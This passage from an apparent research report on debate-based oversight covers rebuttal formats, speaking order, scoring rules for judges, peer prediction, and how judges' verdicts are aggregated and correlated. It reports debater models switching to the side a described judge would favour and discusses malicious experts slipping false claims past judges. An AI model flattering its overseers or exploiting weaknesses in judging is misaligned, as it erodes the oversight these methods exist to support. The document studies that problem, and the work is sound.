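The quotation *q* alone makes the claim *S* more likely than not, while the whole text makes it very unlikely. The opposing expert needs a passage *r* of at most 200 characters that makes P(*S* | *q*, *r*) low, and the text may not contain one. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough. In others, like the claim about the high-school activists, the evidence was spread throughout the review.

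### Rebuttals made of claims

As a remedy, Ought proposed letting a rebuttal be a claim, with its own supporting quotations and its own rebuttal. The honest expert could then answer the claim about the banned film by writing, "The reviewer is excited about the film as art, and none of the subclaims shows excitement about its politics." They could answer the claim about the activists by writing, "The activists are adults in their twenties", and quoting the remark that one has finished college. The judge would no longer have to work out why the expert chose a quotation.

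This freedom makes checking harder. A malicious expert could attack a true claim with a clever misreading, so someone has to judge the rebuttal as well. If each of the four steps in a small tree gets one rebutting claim, judges have at least eight things to assess, and replies to the rebuttals add more. Ought had not tried the remedy when it proposed it. Poorly chosen rebuttals also contributed to two of the nine mistakes, and an expert who picks the wrong quotation may well write the wrong claim too.

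### Who speaks last

Experts who can reply to each other may debate simultaneously, with neither seeing what the other is writing in that round, or sequentially, with the second expert reading the first's turn before replying. Replying second gives an expert an additional opportunity to attack and, in the final round, the chance to make points that nobody can answer. The opposing expert had this advantage in Ought's film-review experiment, because the defender could not respond to the rebuttals.

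Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They had four models debate 145 questions of morality or opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the sequential format, each of the six pairs of models debated 290 times, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

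Speaking last may not be the only reason. Before each sequential debate, the opening model read a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own earlier answer, then chose its side. It tended to choose the side that would please this judge, so it often defended a position it had previously rejected, and its opponent got the other side. But the actual judge had no such outlook and was told to be objective. Carro and colleagues reran each debate with the other model opening, but that model also chose its own side, so the rerun did not remove the problem.

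*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in human judges. In the study, 369 people each read a debate between models about who was guilty in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second.

Here too, something besides order may have caused the difference. The study used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so one pair may have been easier. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Liu and colleagues also barred debaters from introducing new evidence in their closing turns, which probably made speaking last less valuable.

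*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found an advantage for the first speaker among models that debate without a judge. One strong model and two weaker ones took turns answering multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and the majority answer became the group's answer. When the strong model spoke after the others, it had less influence and the group was less accurate. These debaters were free to change their answers, so an early speaker could persuade the rest. The result is a poor guide to debates before a judge, where each expert has to defend a fixed side.

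The evidence does not show which position is better, but it gives organisers good reason to vary the order. In a simultaneous debate, they can show judges the same arguments in both orders, because neither expert's turn refers to the other's turn in that round. Carro and colleagues did this for simultaneous debates but could not for sequential ones, where a reply would then appear before the argument it answers. The order of the possible answers may matter less, since Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders had little effect on their model judges' accuracy.

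Rebuttals made only of quotations have the advantage that half the judges of a step could see the supporting quotations first and the other half the opposing ones. A rebutting claim that responds to a particular argument would be hard to follow if the judge read it before that argument.

### Assigned and chosen sides

Most of these experiments assign each expert a side. This ensures that someone defends the false answer, which a generally truthful model might never choose to do. In ordinary use, however, a model chooses its own answer, and its overseer wants to know whether to believe that answer.

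Kenton and colleagues studied this situation with model judges. In open consultancy, one model argues for the answer it has chosen. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have given on its own, and an opponent argues for the alternative. The judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not, so training a model on their verdicts would reward its mistakes as much as its correct answers. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate did slightly worse when the debater had chosen correctly but much better when it had chosen wrongly. This is a strong reason to provide an opponent even for an expert that is not trying to deceive.

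An expert who can choose a side may choose the one the judge wants to hear. Carro and colleagues found that models often abandoned their earlier answer when given a description of a judge who disagreed with it, but rarely did so without a description. Expecting an opponent did not reliably prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often in debate than in consultancy, but GPT-4o and o3 switched more often.

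Assigning sides avoids this problem but may make false answers easier to defeat. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given before the debate, so an expert that believes a false answer might defend it better than one that was told to. But the models may have been more persuasive only because the judge shared their opinions. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5, compare individual arguments, and it rated those that contradicted the debater's earlier view as clearer and more relevant.

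## Asking judges for probabilities and scoring them

After the experts have argued over a step, the judge reports how likely the step is to hold. A plain yes or no would hide the difference between a judge who finds the step slightly more likely than not to hold and one who is almost certain. If a judge reports 55%, the organisers can ask for more opinions or decline to rely on the step. When Khan and colleagues had people judge finished debate transcripts, dropping every verdict with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct. In the 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues, dropping unsure verdicts raised accuracy from 61% to about 75%.

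### What the judge has to assume

A claim tree needs two kinds of credence. The judge of a subclaim relies on the quotations, while the judge at the top rates the root claim "assuming all of the subclaims are true", as Ought puts it. If *R* is the root claim and *S* means that every subclaim is true, the judge at the top should report P(*R* | *S*), the probability of *R* given *S*. The judge can easily report P(*R*), their general opinion of the root claim, by mistake.

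In the ferry letter, the root claim is that the writer thinks the council should have kept the ferry. One of the two subclaims is that the writer considers the ferry's losses a poor reason to close it. Suppose the judge at the top doubts this, because most people accept that a council cannot fund a loss-making service forever. The judge gives the two subclaims only a 30% chance of both being true. If they are true, the judge thinks the root claim is 95% likely, and otherwise 40%. The judge's general opinion is then

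P(*R*) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565

If a judge reports 57% instead of 95% for a sound step because they doubt the subclaims, that doubt may count against the claim twice, since other judges, who can see the quotations, are already checking the subclaims.

A judge's general opinions can also hide a gap in the argument. In Ought's example of the banned film, the subclaims did not show that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the film's political statement. A judge who assumes that film critics dislike censorship may still find the root claim likely and approve the step without noticing the gap. That judge has not necessarily misunderstood the question, because P(*R* | *S*) should include background knowledge. If nearly all critics felt this way, the root claim would be likely with or without the subclaims. Organisers who want to test the argument therefore need root claims on which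 judges have no strong prior opinion. They could also ask for a credence before and after the judge sees the subclaims.

Judges should consider who chose the quotations they are shown. If an expert has searched the whole ferry letter for praise of the bus and offers only "The bus is punctual", that suggests the letter contains no stronger praise.

### Scores that make honesty pay

Organisers can reward judges for accurate credences, but the obvious way of doing so fails. Suppose a report of *q* earns *q* dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *q* dollars if it is false. A judge who believes that the claim is 70% likely expects to earn

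0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

For a judge who is 70% confident in a claim, the average payment keeps rising with the reported probability *q*. The judge earns an average of 58 cents by honestly reporting 70%, but 70 cents by reporting 100%. A linear score like this pushes judges to report 0% or 100%, which turns their credences back into yes-or-no answers.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport. Let *p* be the probability the judge assigns to the claim and *q* the probability they report. A rule is proper if reporting *q* = *p* maximizes the judge's expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

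The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln *q* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. Scores are never above zero, so the judge is trying to lose as little as possible. The expected score is

E(*q*) = *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

and its slope is

*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)

The slope is zero when *p*(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *q* = *p*. It is positive for any smaller *q* and negative for any larger one, so the honest report is the only maximum. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* proves the same result from the size of the loss. Reporting *q* instead of *p* costs the judge, on average,

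*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*.

The Brier rule penalizes a judge by the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A report of 80% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false. If the judge believes the claim has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The judge's report affects only the second term, and an honest report makes that term zero.

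The table shows the expected linear, logarithmic and Brier scores of a judge who believes the probability is 70%, for each of four probabilities they could report. Higher scores are better, except for the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Report | Linear payment | Brier cost | Logarithmic score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
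| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ |

A judge who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true can expect to lose as much under the Brier rule by reporting 90% as by reporting 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss is greater for reporting 90%.

If the organisers score the judge at the top of a tree on whether the root claim is true, the judge does best by reporting P(*R*), which is the mistake they want to prevent. They can avoid this by cancelling the score whenever a subclaim proves false. The judge then gains or loses only in cases where *S* holds, and does best by reporting P(*R* | *S*). However, many trees for false claims contain a false subclaim, and the organisers learn nothing from those trees about how well the judge at the top did.

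### How debate studies have rewarded judges

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could end a debate or consultancy after any round. Their score was

log₂(*c*) − 0.05*t*

where *c* is their final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and finished at 90% scored −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The charge for continuing doesn't depend on the credence, so honest reporting remains the best policy. The researchers set it at 0.05 so that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if their confidence rose by only two points. Judges still stopped too soon, and a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in human debates came after a single round. The researchers suspect that the time and effort of another round were a cost that their formula left out.

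These scores did not affect anyone's wages. The researchers paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard by average score. While judges were deciding, the screen showed the score they would get for each answer if it turned out to be right. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, so a debater gained by moving a judge from 60% to 80% even though the verdict stayed the same.

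A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three settings were all below −1, with human consultancy lowest at −1.24. The researchers attribute the averages below −1 to the penalty for continuing. The penalty cannot fully explain the human consultancy score, because those sessions averaged 4.0 rounds and so lost at most about 0.2. Without the penalty, these judges would still have scored slightly worse than someone who always said 50%, even though they chose the right answer 74% of the time, because they lost more from confident mistakes than they gained from being right.

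In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges a slider with seven positions, from complete confidence in one answer to complete confidence in the other. The middle position meant abstaining and earned 15 cents. Complete confidence earned 60 cents if the judge was right and lost 60 cents if wrong. The researchers chose these amounts so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, and should use the ends of the slider only above 70%.

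Judges were more confident than these payments justified. Some said they disliked seeming indecisive or thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. The researchers then changed the amounts so that judges could expect to earn more by leaving the middle only if their chance of being right was above 75%. They also told judges that abstaining was a key part of the task and would not disqualify them. Among judges who had read the opening arguments, abstentions rose from 7% to 26%, wrong answers fell from 20% to 13%, and correct answers fell from 73% to 61%. Because the payments and the instructions changed together, it is unclear which made judges more cautious.

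Other studies asked about confidence without rewarding honest reports of it. Liu and colleagues paid judges an extra 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the real culprit, whether they were 51% or 99% sure. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people stated a probability before and after questioning a language model. They could earn a £6 bonus if a model that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). These ratings are not probabilities, because a person guessing between two statements might reasonably choose 0 even though their credence would be 50%.

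Khan and colleagues tried a quadratic score, which belongs to the same family as the Brier rule, while training their judges. The score confused the judges, and many concluded that maximum confidence was the best strategy. The researchers removed it and paid the judges a flat $35 an hour.

### Calibration and the limits on extreme reports

A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they rate at 70% are true, and likewise for every other probability. Researchers often measure this by sorting judgments into ten-point bands of confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of judgments in each band. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the error was 0.11 for human debates and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other three settings. Judges of human debates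 were underconfident below 90%, but judges in every setting were overconfident above 90%. Even in human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that their debate judges were underconfident overall.

Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If half the claims are true, someone who always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated but does not help the organisers tell which claims are true. Proper scoring rules also reward judges for separating true claims from false ones, so this person would score worse than a calibrated judge who could tell them apart.

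Percentages make differences near 0% and 100% look smaller than they are. Odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), show them better. Moving from 50% to 59% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.4, while moving from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. With natural logarithms, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. 100% becomes infinite, so no finite amount of evidence could justify a report of 100% or later correct it.

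One reason to limit extreme reports is that, under the logarithmic rule, a single false claim reported at 100% gives a judge an average score of minus infinity, however well they did on everything else. Khan and colleagues allowed only reports between 5% and 95%. If they had used a base-2 logarithmic score, the worst possible score would have been −4.32. A judge who is rightly 99% sure but has to report 95% would lose only about 0.04 on average. But the limit also hides the difference between a step that is almost certain and one that is very likely.

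### Whether people respond as intended

The proofs assume that judges want the highest average score and can see how to get it. If judges are paid by score, a cautious judge may prefer a smaller but safer payment and report something closer to 50%. To address this, economists developed the binarized scoring rule, in which the score sets the judge's chance of winning a fixed prize. A judge who reports *q* wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *q*² if it is false. An honest report gives the best overall chance of winning, so in theory even a cautious judge should report honestly.

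Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule with students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told participants the probability, such as eight in ten, that the computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one. They then asked how likely the red urn was, so the right answer was the number participants had just read. The instructions always explained that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but only some versions showed the exact chances attached to each report.

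Participants who saw those chances gave wrong reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. The difference was greater when the given probability was not 50%, at 52.8% compared with 20.3%. Among participants who saw the chances, over half of these wrong reports lay between the given probability and 50%. In another version, participants learned their chances gradually from feedback after each round, and their error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

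The numbers made hedging look attractive. If the red urn has an 80% chance, a participant who honestly reports 80% wins the prize 84% of the time, while one who reports 70% wins 83% of the time and one who reports 60% wins 80%. Reporting 70% instead of 80% therefore lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but makes winning much more likely if the urn is blue. A participant who reports 50% wins 75% of the time whichever urn the computer selected, and several participants gave this as their reason for reporting 50%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the error rate to 32.5%, still well above the rate among people who never saw the numbers.

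The finding seems to extend beyond this rule. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) also found more false reports after revealing the incentives of a different method, and attributed these reports to misunderstanding. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that the most popular methods discourage honest reporting.

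Judging a text is harder than repeating a number, so these error rates may not apply to it. The direction of the error may also differ, since Pittsburgh students moved towards 50% while many of the judges Khan and colleagues trained were drawn to the maximum. In both cases, seeing the formula did not help people follow it. The sensible course is to use a proper rule, tell judges truthfully that honest reports score best, and give the details to those who ask. Only one of the 60 students who did not see the numbers asked for them.

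### Auditing a random sample

All these rules require someone to know whether the claim is true. Researchers can choose claims with known answers for an experiment, but in ordinary use the judges are needed because nobody has checked the claim.

One remedy is to check a random sample. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule remains proper even if a check is unlikely. Suppose the organisers have one step in twenty checked against the full text, and they multiply the scores on those steps by twenty. Judges can't tell which steps will be checked, so their best policy is to report honestly on all of them. This works only if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the credence a judge reports. If the organisers mostly checked confident reports, judges could avoid checks by reporting less confidence than they had.

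A random sample also shows how often the verdicts are right overall. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out how many checks this takes. To estimate accuracy to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to check

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

claims. For a margin of five percentage points and a 5% risk of missing it, *n* is 738, whether there are ten thousand claims or ten million.

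Choi and colleagues then tried to reduce this number by grouping answers to thousands of exam questions from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, by the model's stated confidence. They sampled from every group and weighted the results by group size. The confidence need not be well calibrated, because it only determines which group an answer belongs to. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size and 4.56 when they took equal numbers from each. Plain random sampling would have given about 2.8, so proportional sampling helped only a little. It would also suit paid judges, since every report has the same chance of an audit.

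Audits take a lot of work, because each one requires the full reading that factored evaluation is supposed to avoid. They can help when judges lack time, but not when nobody has the skill to tell whether a claim is true, because then nobody can do the audit. A good average score also gives little protection against a malicious expert who needs to get only one important false claim through.

### Paying judges by comparison with each other

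Other methods need no answer key because they compare each judge's report with those of other judges. The simplest pays people when their answers match, which discourages them from reporting things that others are likely to miss, although these observations are the most useful for checking a claim. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognizes the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx does better to label it "lynx", because few others will know the species. Similarly, a judge who notices that a letter is sarcastic, but expects others to take it literally, earns more by pretending to have missed the sarcasm.

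Peer prediction tries to correct this by treating each judge's answer as a forecast of another judge's. Suppose half of all steps are valid, and a judge finds a valid step convincing 80% of the time and an invalid one 30% of the time. The chance that a second judge will find a step convincing is then 66% if the first judge did and 41% if the first did not. The organisers convert each judge's answer into the matching forecast and use a proper scoring rule to score it against the other judge's answer. If the other judge answers honestly, a judge gets the best expected score by answering honestly too.

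But if everyone says "convinced", each forecast of 66% comes true and receives a penalty of 0.11 under the Brier rule, while honest judges receive an average penalty of 0.23. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early versions of peer prediction often had this flaw, but also points to a study in which people did not exploit it. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers did exploit it. They played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon settled on false reports that paid more, while a comparison group on a fixed wage was more truthful. The experiment made cheating easy because the workers played many rounds and could see what each outcome paid. Telling the truth also took no effort that a reward might have encouraged.

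Theorists have reduced the problem. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, with two possible answers and a suitable scoring rule, honest reporting can earn more than any other stable pattern of reports. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which everyone can still give the same uninformative answer, but only the first to report earns anything by doing so. However, *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of methods that do not rely on knowing people's starting beliefs, honest reporting can never earn strictly more than certain agreements to swap labels, such as everyone saying "valid" when they mean "invalid" and vice versa.

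The psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works without knowledge of those starting beliefs. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so answers that are more common than people predicted score well. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose judges predict that 25% of them will reject a step, and 40% do. Rejecting it scores log₂(0.40/0.25) = 0.68, while accepting it scores log₂(0.60/0.75) = −0.32, even though most judges accepted it. A judge who notices that a quotation is misleading therefore has a reason to say so even when outnumbered.

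The original serum needs a large group, though later versions work with two or three people. The original also handles choices between categories instead of probabilities, and it assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs. Judges can collude against it. Because the serum is hard to explain, most experiments have simply told participants that honesty would maximise their reward. This statement often works. In one study that paid people for claiming to recognise names, some of them made up, it removed almost all of the resulting exaggeration. But the statement is true only if the other participants are honest too, so organisers who rely on it may be deceiving their judges. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for paying people without an answer key and concluded that the evidence was too limited to recommend using them yet.

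None of these methods can reveal something that no judge has seen. If the same quotations mislead every judge of a step, each will predict the others' answers correctly and collect the full reward.

Scoring judges against the answers of better-informed people is more promising. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, 1,284 online participants made forecasts under different payment schemes. Participants paid according to how well they predicted the answers of proven expert forecasters were almost as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and more accurate than those paid a flat fee. Step judges could be scored the same way, by how well they predict the verdict of a small panel that reads the whole text. The panel could make mistakes, but it would have the context that the judges lack.

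## Combining many judgments into one verdict

After the judges report their credences, the organisers combine them into one verdict on the root claim using two calculations. The first, ensembling, combines the reports of judges who assessed the same step. The second combines the results across steps. Extra judges on a step can correct each other's mistakes, but each extra step only adds another place where a mistake can happen.

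### Several judges on one step

Suppose five judges rate a step at 20%, 30%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The mean rating is 61%. A majority vote with a threshold of, say, 50% accepts the step, because three of the five ratings exceed it. Ought instead sorted the ratings, took a chosen percentile, and accepted the step if that number exceeded a threshold. The 25th percentile of these five ratings is the second lowest, 30%, so the step fails at the same 50% threshold.

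A percentile often falls between two reports, so Ought interpolated linearly between them. With reports of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the lowest is the 0th percentile and the highest is the 100th, so each of the three gaps between reports covers a third of the percentile scale. The 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way across the first gap, at 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5%.

A low percentile guards against false positives because a minority of judges can block a step. If two of five judges spot a malicious expert's trick, they are outvoted under majority rule, and in a mean the confidence of the other three can outweigh their doubts. The 25th percentile passes the step only if at least four of the five reports exceed the threshold. Ought's judges tended to believe whatever claim they saw, and the mean would have let more false claims through. But two judges who misread an honest step can also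 block it, and Ought's results depended heavily on the choice of percentile and threshold.

Stricter voting doesn't always make a panel better at telling true from false. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small language models, not people, judge short factual claims without a source. Some of the claims were false because of an altered number. Requiring all three models to accept, instead of two, cut the share of these false claims accepted from 42.7% to 20.1%, but also cut the share for true claims from 58.1% to 27.3%. Under either rule, a true claim was about 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as a false one. Unanimity worked better on claims with a swapped name, where it raised this ratio from about 5 to 11.

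### From steps to the root claim

Ought combined steps with the weakest-link rule, which accepts a root claim only if every step in its tree passes. Suppose a tree has three subclaims, each with a credence of 90%, and the judge at the top gives the root claim a 90% chance if all three are true. The weakest-link rule gives 90%, the lowest credence in the tree. Multiplying the four credences instead gives 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and a worst-case bound gives 63%.

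In the earlier notation, with *R* for the root claim and *S* for all the subclaims together,

P(*R*) ≥ P(*S*) × P(*R* | *S*)

The judge at the top has already assumed *S*, so multiplying by their credence needs no further assumption. Estimating P(*S*) from three separate credences is the difficult part.

- The product assumes that the subclaims are independent, which gives 0.9³ = 73% for *S* and 66% for the root claim.
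- The bound assumes nothing about how the subclaims are related. Three doubts of 10% can cover at most 30% of the possibilities, so *S* is at least 70% likely, and 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.
- The weakest-link figure would need the doubts to overlap completely, so that the other subclaims are true whenever the shakiest one is. *S* would then be 90% likely. Even so, the argument would support the root claim only to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

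All three calculations leave out the chance that the root claim is true even though a subclaim is false.

The bound rests on a theorem that Adams and Levine state in a paper on probability and deduction: the doubt about a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. The doubt can be as large as that sum. For example, if exactly one of 100 lottery tickets will win, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. For the claim that every ticket will lose, taking the weakest link gives 99% and multiplying the chances gives 37%. The bound gives 0%, which is correct because one ticket must win.

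The weakest-link rule makes more sense as a way to sort claims than as a probability. It assumes that an expert defending a false claim must include a bad step somewhere, that judges will recognize that step, and that they will find every step for a true claim convincing. Suppose one tree has four steps at 90% and another has steps at 99%, 99%, 99% and 65%. Their products are almost equal, at 66% and 63%, but the second tree has an obvious place to look for a lie, and a threshold of 75% rejects only that tree. The rule is weak against an expert who spreads the doubt over many steps, since twenty steps at 90% would all pass even though their product is 12%.

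Engineers face the same choice with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a fragment of such an argument about AI and cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each part needed about 99.3% under either the product or the bound. The paper lists independence among the bound's assumptions, but the bound holds without it. The two methods diverged when the parts were less certain, and one set of illustrative figures gave 20% by the product and zero by the bound.

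Barrett and colleagues also point out that these methods penalize thoroughness, because every additional uncertain claim lowers the total. An expert who spells out a hidden assumption therefore gets a lower score than one who leaves it out. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which presents a way of building safety cases, describes the same effect with verbal ratings and suggests that "the product of 15 to 25 highs yields medium". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby propose choosing the calculation based on how independent and diverse the subclaims are. This would suit claim trees in which two subclaims are alternative reasons for the same conclusion, since either might be enough alone.

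### How mistakes add up

Judges also sometimes reject sound steps. If a single judge accepts each sound step 90% of the time, a true claim with five steps passes the weakest-link rule only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. For a tree of depth 5 with 121 steps, the chance is about three in a million. These figures assume that mistakes on different steps are independent. If they aren't, the chance for five steps could be anywhere from 50%, if no two mistakes ever happened together, to 90%, if mistakes always happened on all five steps at once.

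Giving each step to several judges recovers much of the lost accuracy. The table covers five-step trees in which each step has its own judges. Each judge accepts a sound step 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, independently of the others. Each false claim has exactly one unsound step.

| Rule for each step | Judgments per true claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
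|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5 | 59% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 25 | 96% | 16% |
| At least four of five | 25 | 65% | 2% |
| All five | 25 | 7% | 0.03% |
| Ask until one answer leads by three votes | About 19 | 99% | 7% |

A majority of five accepts most of the true claims but still accepts many false ones. Requiring four of five, as the 25th percentile does, rejects nearly all the false claims but also a third of the true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false positive is than a false negative. The last rule accepts more true claims and fewer false ones than the majority of five, and uses fewer judgments, because it stops early on easy steps and collects more judgments on contested ones.

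That rule comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. If each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first answer to lead by *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that the same formula applies to a finished vote with a margin of *k*. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 14 voters is right 93.8% of the time on average, but an 8 to 6 majority is right only 84.5% of the time, the same rate as for two voters who agree. Organisers should therefore record the margin as well as the verdict.

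Meyerson and colleagues used the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes over a million moves. For each move, they sampled answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, until one answer led by three. The system finished without an error. They showed that the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total work for *s* steps grows in proportion to *s* log *s*. For judges who are right 90% of the time, a lead of four would be enough to accept 98% of true claims with 121 steps. This would take about five judgments per step, or about 600 in all.

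Voting is less suited to judging claims than to solving this puzzle. Each move had one right answer, and the instructions included the strategy for finding it. The model's mistakes were also scattered. When the researchers ran it twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. In a claim tree, a malicious expert picks quotations to mislead the judges. If a quotation misleads 80% of judges, a majority of five will be wrong 94% of the time, and adding more judges will make the wrong verdict more likely.

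### When judges err together

Judges who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because some steps are more misleading than others. If each judge has an 80% chance of being right on every step, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But suppose every judge gets three-quarters of the steps right, and the rest mislead four judges in five. Average accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of five is right only 76% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

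Correlation measures how far mistakes coincide. It is 0 if one judge's mistake says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. Let each vote count as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, let *p* be each judge's accuracy, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges. A single vote has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and any two votes have covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Adding up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *n*², gives the variance of the average vote:

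(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With independent judges, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With correlated judges, it never falls below ρ*p*(1 − *p*), however many the organisers add. Dividing the variance of one vote by that of the average gives the effective number of votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges is 0.4, five judges provide about as much information as 1.9 independent judges, and nine provide about as much as 2.1. No panel of any size can provide more than 2.5 independent judges would.

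The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In the example with misleading steps, the correlation is 0.75. It would also be 0.75 if judges all gave the same answer three-quarters of the time and voted independently otherwise, but a majority of five would then be right 84% of the time instead of 76%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits this point to Kaniovski, who calculated the best and worst majority accuracy compatible with a given correlation. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-market predictions by three models, proves that a majority of three becomes less accurate as correlation rises, under the common assumptions that voters are equally accurate and that their shared accuracy varies from case to case in a standard way.

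Correlation limits how much extra judges can repair a claim tree. Suppose judges accept 90% of sound steps, share a single opinion 40% of the time and vote independently otherwise. A majority of five then accepts a sound step

0.6 × 99.1% + 0.4 × 90% = 95.5%

of the time, and a true claim with five steps passes 79% of the time instead of 96%. An unlimited supply of judges would raise this only to 82%.

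### Panels of model judges

Most measurements of correlated errors come from panels of language models, which organisers might use in place of human judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers' families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task is close to what the judge of a step does. An answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

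The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong in about 0.02% of those cases.

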